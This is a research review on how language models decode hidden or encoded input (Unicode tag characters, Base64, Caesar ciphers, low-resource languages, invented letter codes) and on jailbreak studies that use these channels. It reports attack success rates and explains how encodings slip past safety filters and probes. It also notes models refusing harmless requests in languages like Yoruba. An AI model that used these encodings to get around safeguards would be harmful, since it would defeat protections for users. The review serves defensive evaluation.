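Variation selectors follow much the same pattern. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* that GPT-4's tokenizer splits 92% of them into four tokens, and the first two tokens are the same in all three of their examples. Yet models needed help to read Butler's messages, which suggests that a regular pattern is not enough. This favours training text as the explanation, since no official list pairs the selectors with letters.

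The comparison is imperfect because Butler's scheme shifts every letter by 16 places, so the final bits no longer match ASCII. Adding 917,760 to each ASCII number instead would also produce variation selectors, but would keep the final eight bits intact. If a model read tags well and this second encoding badly, the case for training text as the explanation would be much stronger.

Gao and colleagues also searched for meaningless strings of 800 or 1,200 selectors that would get models to answer harmful questions. They succeeded with 80% to 100% of 50 questions on four open models from 2023 and 2024, so invisible characters can evidently affect a model even when they carry no message.

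### Removing the characters

Tags are probably the easiest unintended channel to document. The whole block is published by Unicode and has only 128 code points, so one line in an inventory can describe it. *Ascii Smuggling*, part of the manual for garak, an open-source program that scans language models for weaknesses, describes ready-made tests for both tags and variation selectors. A developer can also delete the block from all input without knowing how well the model reads it.

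Ordinary text cleaning doesn't reliably remove invisible characters. Many programs apply Unicode normalization, which converts different ways of writing the same text into one standard form. The form called NFKC turns Blackboard Bold and wide Latin letters into plain ones, so a model that receives the normalized text sees only ordinary letters. But Unicode defines no plain equivalent for tag characters, so NFKC leaves them in place, as trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* notes. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), which studies hidden marks in 40 languages, found that inserted invisible characters always survived normalization but were always lost when the text was re-encoded during copying and pasting. Butler reports that variation selectors survive most copying, so developers can't count on copying to remove them.

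Deleting tag characters in Java can create new ones, because Java stores each one as two halves. If one pair sits inside another, deleting the inner pair joins the outer halves into a new tag character, so AWS advises repeating the deletion until the text stops changing. Its sample Java code also deletes stray halves, but it checks only the last 16 bits of each code point, so the published version would also delete all of Sutton SignWriting, a script for sign languages, and about 2,000 rare Chinese characters.

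Deleting the tags themselves has few drawbacks. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales may reach the model as plain black flags, which AWS considers acceptable for most businesses. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) proposes that teachers could hide tags in an assignment to catch students who paste it into a chatbot, and deleting the tags would defeat this.

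The other invisible characters have more uses in ordinary writing. Several Indian scripts need zero-width joiners to form letters correctly, many emoji use the same joiner to combine several characters, and Arabic and Hebrew texts may contain invisible marks that control direction. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting code points in three kinds of display and found 130 that showed nothing, but warns that other software might show some of them. That list doesn't include variation selectors. Deleting every invisible character would damage a lot of legitimate text, and a filter that missed any two would leave enough for Rehberger's binary code.

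Looking for long runs of tag characters does less damage. Rehberger's scanner raises a serious alert for more than ten in a row, and the emoji for England's flag has only six. When he scanned two public collections of Skills, he found ordinary emoji and a few test files for other scanners, but no hidden instructions.

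## Base64, Caesar shifts and other familiar codes

Base64 and the simple ciphers in puzzle books are harder to filter out than invisible tag characters, because they use ordinary letters and digits and people have good reasons to paste them into a chatbot. A developer needs to know how well the model reads these codes and what it does with the decoded message.

### Common shifts and rare ones

A Caesar cipher, or letter shift, replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, returning to "a" after "z". There are 25 possible shifts, and the same procedure decodes them all, so a person who can decode one can decode the rest. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) notes that internet forums use a shift of 13, known as ROT13, to hide puzzle answers and spoilers, and that shifts of 1 and 3 are common in tutorials. A model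 that decodes only these more popular shifts has probably learned them from examples without learning the general procedure.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Caesar shifts in *Embers of Autoregression*. They encoded 100 sentences from a news website with every shift from 1 to 25, told each model which shift they had used and showed it an example. They also counted how often each shift appears in C4, a large public collection of web text.

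| Shift | "Nairobi" becomes | Use in C4 | Sentences GPT-4 decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Objspcj | Common | 82% |
| 2 | Pcktqdk | Rare | 2% |
| 3 | Qdlurel | Common | 76% |
| 13 | Anvebov | Most common | At least 50% |

GPT-4 scored below 3% at all 22 of the less common shifts. GPT-3.5 scored 21% at a shift of 13 and close to 0% at every other shift. Scores didn't match the shifts' popularity exactly, since GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at 13. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained a different mix of documents from C4.

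GPT-4's wrong answers could be fluent. It decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", written in a shift of 12, as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." In one simple cipher, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable strings of words, so part of its success came from guessing what people usually write. A test that uses only ordinary sentences will therefore overstate how well a model can read a password or a list of names in the same code.

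Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, do much better on rare shifts. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did about equally well at shifts of 12 and 13 on ordinary sentences, but better at 13 on less probable text. Its accuracy at decoding shifts ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rarer shift, 12, so a model with a tight reasoning limit might fail at a code it could otherwise read.

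### Decoding scores since then

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *CipherBank*. They gave models three pairs of plain and encoded text without stating the rule, and marked an answer correct only if every character of a new message was right. On ROT13, scores ranged from 0.38% for Mixtral 8x22B to 83.21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. Claude also had the best average over the nine ciphers, 45%, with o1 second at 41%. But o1 did slightly better than Claude on Atbash, which reverses the alphabet, swapping "a" with "z" and "b" with "y". On text written backwards, o1 scored 15% and Claude 64%, so a model's score on one simple code is a poor guide to its score on another.

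Scores also depend on the test. Gemini 1.5 Pro decoded 55% of the ROT13 messages in CipherBank. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) gave the same model harmless texts in a Caesar cipher, and it got 4% exactly right. Their worked example uses a shift of 3, which is also common on the web, so the gap in scores may come from the prompts and texts as much as from the shift.

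The most detailed Base64 scores come from *Base64Bench*, a test published in October 2025. Models encode and decode 1,700 strings of 34 kinds, including common words, web addresses and random characters, without tools and with little or no reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 73.7% and GPT-5 65.8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decoded 58% of random strings about 130 characters long, which it can't have memorized, so it must carry out something like the actual conversion. The smallest models handled some common words but failed on random strings, as one would expect if they had only memorized fragments.

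Exact-match scores can understate how much of a message a model recovers. When *Base64Bench* accepted answers at least 95% similar to the right one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose to 91.6%. Most English sentences are still readable with a few wrong characters, although a password with the same errors wouldn't work.

Three newer Claude models have no score because they refused the task or set off Anthropic's output filters too often. The test's creator suspected that they would have scored the highest. A test can therefore leave out the models that read a code best, even when its strings are harmless.

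By October 2026, the leading companies' models could decode Base64 with little difficulty. In a control test for *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), a study of hidden messages, GPT and Gemini each recovered all 87 messages encoded in plain Base64, and Claude recovered 86.

### Harmful requests in cipher, 2023

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) used a method they called CipherChat to test how models respond to encoded harmful requests. They sent requests in English and Chinese to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, with 199 from each of 11 areas of risk. For English, they used Morse, Atbash, a Caesar shift of 3 and the numeric ASCII codes of the letters. They didn't try Base64. The prompt told the model to act as an expert in the code, explained how the code worked and gave three encoded examples of harmful exchanges.

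For each code, people checked 50 replies and counted the natural and relevant ones as valid. GPT-4 itself then judged which replies were unsafe. The table gives the results for English requests about crime.

| Code | Valid, GPT-3.5 | Valid, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-4, harmful examples | Unsafe, GPT-4, harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morse | 0% | 86% | 55.3% | 39.7% |
| Caesar | 0% | 94% | 73.4% | 25.6% |
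| ASCII codes | 48% | 100% | 68.3% | 2.0% |
| Atbash | 0% | 24% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Plain English described as a cipher | 100% | 96% | 70.9% | 1.0% |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was less safe than GPT-3.5 in cipher because it understood more. But the requests in the last row were in ordinary English, and GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers to 70.9% of them when the prompt called them a cipher. When the prompt included the same harmful examples but didn't mention ciphers, the figure was 1.0%. Much of the effect must therefore have come from the prompt's framing rather than any code.

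The column with harmless examples better shows what the codes contributed. GPT-4 still answered unsafely 39.7% of the time in Morse and 25.6% in the Caesar shift, compared with 1.0% for plain English in the same framing, which fits mismatched generalization. The ASCII results fit it less well, because GPT-4 read the ASCII codes best but gave unsafe answers only 2.0% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues also made up ciphers that replaced each letter of the alphabet with a random one. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 couldn't use them even after more than ten examples, and the paper concluded that letter codes absent from pretraining cannot work. However, later models have learned such codes from a prompt.

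Two other models in the study would have had an attack success rate of zero, for different reasons. Claude 2 gave valid replies to 96% of the requests in ASCII codes, and none of its replies was unsafe. Falcon-Chat, an open model with 180 billion weights, gave no valid replies.

### Fewer harmful answers, less understanding

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) counts refusals and comprehension failures separately. The study rewrites 300 harmful requests in six other forms each, making 2,100 prompts including the originals. Five small open models from Google, Meta and Mistral, with 3 to 9 billion weights, answered every prompt once, giving 10,500 responses.

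Each response received one of four labels. A harmful response gave practical help with the request. A safe response showed that the model understood the request but gave no practical help. In a comprehension failure, the model misunderstood the request, for example by answering a different question. An indeterminate response was empty or garbled. Fixed rules labelled empty responses and short refusals, and a much larger model labelled the rest.

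| Form of the request | Harmful | Safe | Comprehension failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 22.87% | 76.87% | 0.27% |
| With emoji | 20.27% | 79.60% | 0.13% |
| With invisible characters | 17.20% | 82.13% | 0.67% |
| Cyrillic look-alike letters | 16.87% | 76.33% | 6.33% |
| Digits for letters ("N41r0b1") | 2.40% | 60.40% | 36.47% |
| Digits, look-alikes and emoji | 2.40% | 62.40% | 34.47% |
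| Base64 | 0.13% | 32.93% | 65.60% |

The models' share of safe responses fell by more than half from plain English to Base64. An evaluator who counted every response that wasn't harmful as a refusal would instead report that the refusal rate rose from 77.13% to 99.87%, which would make the models look almost perfectly safe.

Each encoded prompt has a plain-English original, so Maddula could also compare the responses to each request in both forms. The models had answered 343 requests harmfully in plain English. In Base64, only 34 of these (about one in ten) led to safe responses, while 299 led to comprehension failures and 10 to indeterminate responses.

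Some of the failures are easy to miss. Mistral 7B's reply to a Base64 request about ransomware began with a claim to have decoded it, followed by the opening lines of *Hamlet*. The reply to another harmful request was a recipe for tomato sauce. A safety filter would find nothing wrong with either reply, but they were harmless only because the model failed to decode the requests. That protection would disappear if the developer switched to a model that could read Base64 or gave this one a decoding tool.

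The average also hides large differences between models. Gemma 2 9B failed to understand Base64 16% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 27%, while the other three models failed between 92% and 97% of the time. Mistral 7B gave 85% of all the harmful answers in the study, so the fall from 22.87% to 0.13% mostly reflects Mistral's results.

Maddula left a sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, out of the main results. It returned nothing for the 300 Base64 prompts. The generation settings seem to have caused this, because the model replied to all 46 prompts in a rerun without an output limit. Its harmful rate of zero therefore reflects neither refusal nor comprehension.

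The 65.60% figure may be too high. A person who checked 29 of the comprehension failures in the three hardest forms agreed with 19 and thought 6 were actually safe responses. Maddula also ran the models with heavily rounded weights to save memory, which may have made them worse at decoding.

The study's biggest gap is that it has no harmless requests in the same forms. Without them, one can't tell whether a model had trouble with the code or was reacting to the harmful content. Safe responses are also hard to interpret, because a model might refuse any block of Base64 without decoding it. Llama 3.1 8B handled about 73% of the Base64 requests safely according to the labels, although it did very poorly in *Base64Bench*. It may have recognized a few alarming words, or it may have refused text that looked suspicious. Sending it the Base64 question about the capital of Kenya would help show which.

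### Harmless controls

Maskey and colleagues compared 78 harmless texts with 100 harmful requests, asking models only to decode them, not to act on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 99% of the harmless texts in a Caesar cipher exactly, but only 64% of the harmful requests. In Morse code the figures were 95% and 61%. Testing only harmful requests would have badly underestimated how well Claude read either code.

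Refusal is the most likely reason for those gaps, but not for every gap in the study. In Atbash, Claude's exact-match score fell from 90% on harmless texts to 58% on harmful requests, but its decoded versions of the harmful requests were still 92% similar to the originals on average, so most of the drop must have come from small mistakes. In Morse, GPT-4o decoded 86% of both kinds of text, so the harmful content made no difference. The comparison is imperfect because the harmless texts also differed in length and style.

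Safety filters need the same check. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two small filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in 19 encodings. In one encoding, which adds accent-like marks to the letters, WildGuard blocked 25 of the harmful prompts. Those blocks are no evidence that it had read the encoded prompts, because it also blocked 44 of the harmless prompts when they were in plain text with the same surrounding instructions.

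### Looking inside the model

A model processes text in a stack of layers, and researchers who have its weights can record the numbers that each layer computes. They can then fit a simple formula, called a probe, that uses those numbers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If a probe fitted on plain English also works on encoded text, the model may have recovered the harmful meaning, even if its reply gives no sign of it.

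In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) used this approach to find where refusal begins in three small models. In each model, a component in the middle layers that Frank calls a gate helps start the refusal, and components in later layers strengthen it. Frank then taught the models a random letter-substitution cipher through examples in the prompt and measured the probe's score on 120 prompts per model, in plain text and in cipher.

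| Model | Prompts | Score in plain text | Score in cipher | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese political topics | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful requests | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | Harmful requests | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% |

The gate also had much less influence when the text was in cipher. By one measure, its effect fell by about 99% in Phi and Gemma and by 70% in Qwen. Instead of refusing, the models mostly tried to decode the text or solve it as a puzzle. Frank did not measure whether the responses gave harmful help.

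In Phi-4-mini, encoded harmful prompts scored about the same as harmless ones at the gate, in layer 13, but their score rose above the harmless level in layers 24 to 29. The model may have decoded their meaning too late to affect the gate. Frank leaves this open because processing a cipher could also cause the later rise.

Frank also copied the gate's activity from the plain version of each prompt into the encoded one. An automated check found that Phi-4-mini then refused 58 of 120 encoded prompts, up from none. So the later layers could still produce a refusal if the gate triggered one, although this doesn't show that they had understood the cipher. The same experiment had no effect on Qwen, but the check found that Qwen had refused only 9 of the 120 plain prompts, so there were few refusals to restore.

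In Qwen, harmless prompts in plain text averaged 110.5 on the probe, and the encoded political prompts scored less than half of that. Because the score fell so far below the harmless level, the drop probably reflects the strangeness of the text as well as a loss of political content.

Zhang and colleagues found that a probe can seem to detect harmful content even in encodings that the underlying model can't decode. A standard statistical test suggested that their probe could detect harmful content in 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard. In one Caesar shift, Llama Guard appeared to recognize the harm in 77 of 100 prompts but blocked none of them. The general-purpose model underlying Llama Guard couldn't decode that shift at all, so the probe had almost certainly picked up some surface feature of the text. The two underlying models failed completely on 12 and 14 of the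 encodings.

After stricter controls, three encodings remained for each filter, and none was a real cipher. The best evidence came from text with invisible characters between the letters, where Llama Guard apparently registered the harmful content but let the prompt through in about 8 of 100 cases, and WildGuard in about 7. More training on which prompts to block might fix those cases, but it can't help a filter that never recovers the meaning. Neither filter blocked more than 2 in 100 prompts written in real ciphers, and Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the filters had decoded the rest.

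### What an inventory entry needs

A model may understand a code such as Base64 only partly, or only under some conditions. A useful entry therefore needs to report how accurately the model reads harmless messages in the code, and how often it answers, refuses or misreads requests written in it. The entry also needs to state the model version, the tools available, the kind of text tested and whether the model could reason before answering.

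Published results rarely show both how well a model understands a code and how it treats requests written in that code. CipherChat comes close for GPT-4 in 2023, reporting that 86% of replies in Morse were valid and 39.7% were unsafe when the examples were harmless. *Base64Bench* measures Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy in Base64 in detail, but not how the model treats requests. Maddula reports that Gemma 2 9B responded safely to 83% of harmful requests in Base64, but doesn't test whether it would have answered a harmless one.

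## Languages with little training text

Natural languages are the easiest input channels to name, because linguists have already listed them. Ethnologue, the catalogue behind Our World in Data's *living languages*, covers more than 7,000. Chang and Bafna (2025), in *ChiKhaPo*, put the number of written languages and dialects at over 3,800. A developer could easily copy such a list, but finding out which of the languages a model understands is much harder. The broadest translation benchmark Chang and Bafna knew of covered 212 languages.

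*ChiKhaPo* is probably the closest thing to an inventory of the languages that models understand. In its simplest test, a model translates single words into English, such as the Malay "ujan" (rain), and is scored on how many it gets right. Bilingual word lists exist for far more languages than translated sentences do, so this test covers 2,746 languages. All six leading models that Chang and Bafna tried struggled on the benchmark. Word scores were correlated with scores for translating whole sentences, so they give a rough idea of comprehension. However, a model can translate many of the words in a request correctly and still misinterpret the request.

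The catalogues also leave out much of what people type. "Kenya ki rajdhani kya hai?" is Hindi for "What is the capital of Kenya?", written in Latin letters. "Capital city ya Kenya ni ipi?" is the same question in a mix of English and Swahili. Many people write like this every day, but there is no agreed list of the dialects, spellings and mixtures in use.

### GPT-4 in 2023

Researchers call a language with little text in the training data a low-resource language. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate into twelve languages, four of them low-resource. They sent the translated requests to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and sorted them by hand.

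The best-known result in "Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4" is a 79% attack success rate in low-resource languages, compared with less than 1% in English. The 79% counts a request as a success if GPT-4 answered it in any of four such languages, so the attacker had four tries at each request. The rates for single languages were lower.

| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear | Answered, as a share of clear replies |
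|---|---|---|---|---|
| isiZulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% | 76% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% | 49% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% | 86% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% | 47% |
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% | 1% |

Attacks on GPT-4 succeeded less often in Hmong than in Scots Gaelic, but GPT-4 refused fewer than 5% of the Hmong requests. Most of the other replies were unclear. Some of these show comprehension, because GPT-4 often named the language or translated the request into English instead of answering it. Others were nonsense or misreadings, such as taking a computer "script" for the script of a play. Yong and colleagues did not determine how many of the unclear replies came from bad translations and how many from GPT-4's weak grasp of the language.

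If success in one language had been independent of success in another, the combined rate would have been 84%, not far above the actual 79%. Different requests therefore got through in different languages, perhaps because Google Translate garbled different requests in each language or because GPT-4 had different gaps in its vocabulary.

### Newer models

Translation alone is now a much less effective way to get harmful answers. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested it on seven models from 2024 and 2025, using fewer than 50 requests in Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of requests in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4%, in isiZulu. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which some leading models gave harmful answers more often in English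 than in lower-resource languages, though according to that study, part of the reversal is due to the limited abilities of weaker models.

The improvement has not reached every model. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 harmful requests in seven African languages, with native speakers correcting the machine translations. GPT-5.2 answered 1% of the requests in English and at most 8% in any African language. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 2% in English and at most 10% in any African language. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, also answered 2% in English, so it would have looked as safe as Opus in an English-only test. But it answered 11% in Swahili, 47% in Chichewa and 58% in Yoruba.

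*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a literature review from August 2026, still finds low-resource languages more vulnerable across the research as a whole. Some of its evidence is old, including the 79% figure for GPT-4, but it also cites a 2026 study of 12 Indic languages in which safety got steadily worse as the amount of text in a language fell.

### When a bad translation makes a channel look closed

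Marx and Dunaiski also tested longer conversations that approach a harmful goal in steps. They translated 537 recorded English conversations with Google Translate, then translated the results back into English. They kept only the 55 conversations whose back-translations scored well above average on three measures of similarity to the originals. A program sent these conversations to the models one message at a time.

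In a second round, native speakers corrected the first message and then carried on the conversation themselves, adapting to the model's replies. The table shows the share of conversations that produced harmful content.

| Language | Automatic translation | Human testers | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.73% (no translation) | 88.05% | 15.32 |
| Afrikaans | 69.35% | 89.39% | 20.04 |
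| Swahili | 62.34% | 63.33% | 0.99 |
| isiZulu | 49.09% | 61.74% | 12.65 |
| isiXhosa | 45.71% | 58.02% | 12.31 |

The study's introduction gives the rises as 12.31% for isiXhosa and 312.65% for isiZulu. The second figure is evidently a misprint for 12.65, and both rises are in percentage points. In relative terms, success rose by 27% in isiXhosa and 26% in isiZulu.

Marx and Dunaiski say these rises confirm that bad translation, not stronger safety training, had kept the automatic rates low. But the English rate also rose by 15 points, with no translation to correct, so the whole effect may come from human testers adapting to the replies. The two rounds also used different models. The automatic rates are consistent with 55 conversations with each of seven models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, the hardest to attack. The human testers used only three models, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was not among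 them. The human samples were also small, and individual isiZulu testers had success rates from 29% to 79%.

The automatic round provides better evidence, since the models gave more gibberish and off-topic replies to isiXhosa and isiZulu than to the other languages. Either the translations were poor or the models knew these languages less well. These explanations are hard to separate because a language with little text online tends to be difficult for both Google Translate and the model.

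If a model answers a machine-translated question sensibly, it can read the language, but a nonsensical answer doesn't show that it can't. The translation itself may have been nonsense, and the model might have answered well if a native speaker had written the question. For the same reason, a low attack success rate with machine-translated requests is weak evidence that the model is safe.

Even a careful translation can weaken an attack for reasons unrelated to comprehension. Lee and colleagues had professional translators translate adversarial requests about security threats into Korean, and models gave less harmful help than in English. Some of the jailbreak tricks in the requests apparently worked only in English. When the researchers removed the tricks and asked directly, closed models gave only slightly less harmful help in Korean than in English, and open models gave more.

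### Misread requests and unreliable judges

*TukaBench* labels each reply as a harmful answer, a refusal, or a "deflection", which is meant to catch comprehension failures. On average across 16 models, the share of harmful answers was nearly the same in English (15.8%) and six African languages (17.2%), but refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7% and deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%.

GPT-4.1 assigned those labels. To check them, Akinode and colleagues asked three native speakers of each language to label five models' replies to the same 50 harmful requests, and used the majority label.

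| Language | Refused | Harmful | Deflected | Agreement between GPT-4.1 and the speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% | 79.8% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% | 69.5% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% | 66.1% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% | 60.6% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% | 57.8% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% | 57.0% |

Amharic and Igbo had the fewest harmful answers of the six languages, but this alone doesn't show that the models were safest in them, since they refused far less often in both than in Swahili. The automatic judge was least reliable in the languages where deflections were most common. Newer judges did only slightly better overall. Gemini 3.5 agreed with the speakers 69.5% of the time and Claude Opus 5 68.2%, compared with 65.1% for GPT-4.1.

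The speakers labelled 25.7% of GPT-5.2's replies harmful, while GPT-4.1 labelled 9.3% harmful over the full set of requests in the same languages. For GPT-4o's replies, the rates were 47.0% and 23.5%, and the other three models showed the same pattern. The speakers' 50 requests may have been harder than average, although Akinode and colleagues describe the sample as representative. If it was, GPT-4.1 missed many harmful replies, and its low rates for newer models in African languages may be underestimates. Nobody labelled the English replies by hand, so GPT-4.1 may have missed some harmful ones there too.

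Native speakers can disagree too. In Amharic, the three speakers each chose a different label for 36 of 250 replies. The rows in the table still add up to 100%, so these replies must be counted in one of the columns. If they are all counted as deflections, the true Amharic figure is nearer 49%.

Deflections are a loose measure of comprehension, because GPT-4.1, the judge, was told to count any irrelevant, incomplete or evasive reply as one. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of harmful requests in English, which it understands. Harmless requests make a better test, since a model has less reason to evade them. Across eight models, deflections of harmless requests averaged 13% in English, 18% in Swahili and 38% in Yoruba. The 25-point gap between English and Yoruba probably comes mostly from models failing to understand Yoruba or from the judge misreading it.

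As models get better at a language, they may give harmful answers to some requests they would previously have deflected. On a set of requests written for African settings, the deflection rate in Amharic fell from 50.1% for Grok-3 to 27.4% for Grok-4.3, while the rate of harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%.

Mixing languages can have a similar effect. When Akinode and colleagues mixed English into the same set of requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro's deflections fell from about 60% to 9%, and its harmful answers rose from about 3% to 27%. Qwen 3.5 instead deflected twice as many mixed requests as unmixed ones. An inventory therefore needs separate entries for Yoruba and for mixed Yoruba and English.

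Finding qualified people is a bigger obstacle to doing more of this than money. At 20 cents a label, the 750 human labels for one language cost $150. *TukaBench* leaves out the smallest languages because qualified people are hard to find, and each of its seven languages has more than 10 million speakers. Researchers can avoid grading free text by offering fixed answers and measuring which one the model gives a higher probability, as *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) does, but somebody who knows the language still has to write or check the questions.

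### Does the model recognize the harm?

A model that answers a harmful request in Amharic may not have detected the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tried to find out which by examining the internals of three open models from 2024: Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

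They first measured refusals in 23 languages, using machine-translated prompts. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. The models refused about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

Aziz and colleagues next looked for a pattern that marks harmful requests. At each layer, a model represents the prompt's last token as a list of numbers, *h*. They averaged these lists over harmful prompts in the high-resource languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction *v*. A prompt's harmfulness score is *h · v*, which measures how far *h* extends in that direction.

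Removing this direction from a middle layer cut refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in the other two models, which shows that the direction helps cause refusals.

They then scored prompts in the low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts scored lower on average than in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Adding the direction brought back many refusals, though low-resource languages needed more of it.

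Finally, they built a small classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to predict whether a prompt is harmful. The method adds the direction for prompts classified as harmful and removes it for the rest. They set the threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%.

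Aziz and colleagues conclude that a complete lack of information about harm can't explain many of the failures. This conclusion is well supported but narrower than their title. *Minionese* (2026) cites research that attributes such failures to a weaker separation between harmful and harmless requests outside English, which doesn't require the separation to be absent.

The requests that the models still did not refuse also complicate the title's claim. For Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 94% of them, which looks more like a failure of recognition. For Qwen, the classifier had flagged 68% of them and the method had added the direction, but the model still didn't refuse. For Llama, the classifier had flagged about half and missed the rest. Without examples from the low-resource languages, the method made Llama worse at telling harmful from harmless requests than it was with no intervention.

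A bigger problem is that the study counted garbled and irrelevant replies as failures to refuse. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones, as one would expect if it understood very little of either. The harmfulness score doesn't establish understanding, because the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from a different dataset. A model could separate the two groups by recognizing a few words such as "bomb" without understanding the requests, much as Zhang and colleagues' probe seemed to detect harm in ciphers that the underlying model couldn't decode. Adding the direction restored refusals, but that doesn't prove understanding either, since earlier research found that the same kind of intervention makes models refuse harmless requests.

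The classifier also worked on harmful requests that native speakers had translated, edited or written, so the separation isn't just a product of machine translation. The pattern resembles the delay Frank saw under ciphers, where signs of harm appeared too late to trigger a refusal. A stricter test would compare harmful and harmless requests that use nearly the same words.

### The people who write in these languages

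Deleting invisible tag characters barely affects users, but blocking a language shuts out the people who speak it. According to Yong and colleagues, about 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages, and these speakers have as much interest as anyone else in being understood.

Some models already handle languages with little training text badly. Qwen2.5 refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba, compared with 0.4% in English. Aziz and colleagues' method raised the Yoruba figure to 48.6%, though it was the most selective of the methods they compared. Another method, given the same examples, made the three models refuse an average of 52.8% of harmless requests across the six low-resource languages. A developer who tested only harmful requests would miss these refusals and might conclude that the method had improved the models.

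Extending safety training to more languages is a better aim than blocking those languages, provided that the developer also checks how the model handles harmless requests in each one. A list of the languages would help speakers as well as safety testers. A Yoruba speaker, for example, could see how often the model misreads or refuses ordinary questions before relying on it for advice about a medicine or a contract.

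## Codes invented during a conversation

Linguists have catalogued the world's languages, but nobody can list in advance the codes that users will invent, since making one takes only a minute. For example, a user might tell a model to write "i" for "a", "o" for "i", "n" for "o" and "a" for "n", and to leave all other letters alone. "What is the capital of Kenya?" then becomes "Whit os the cipotil nf Keayi?", and the correct answer, "Nairobi", becomes "Aiornbo".

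The 2023 CipherChat paper concluded that letter codes absent from pretraining could not work. Later experiments tested how well models learn such codes from a prompt and how difficult a code they can handle.

### Teaching a model a new alphabet

Huang, Li and Tang (2024), in *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, generated codes at random and taught them to models from several companies. Each code is a bijection, which means every letter has its own replacement and anyone who knows the mapping can reverse it. The prompt states the whole mapping, then gives ten English passages with their encoded versions and some practice exchanges in the code. The model picks up the code through in-context learning, in which it can use the pairs earlier in the prompt to work out which letter each encoded letter stands for.

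This is harder than it sounds, because models read tokens and a token often covers several letters. The teaching material is also long, with a ten-example prompt taking roughly 25,000 to 50,000 tokens.

Huang and colleagues controlled the difficulty through a code's *dispersion* and *encoding length*. Dispersion is the number of letters that don't map to themselves, so plain English has a dispersion of 0, the code above has 4, and a code that changes every letter has 26. Encoding length is the number of characters that replace each letter, which can be more than one because a code can also replace letters with numbers of two or more digits.

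Dispersion, the number of letters a code moves, is a rough measure of difficulty. A code that moves only e, t, a and o has a dispersion of 4 and changes more than a third of the letters in ordinary English text. A code that moves only j, q, x and z has the same dispersion but changes less than 1% of the letters, leaving most sentences untouched.

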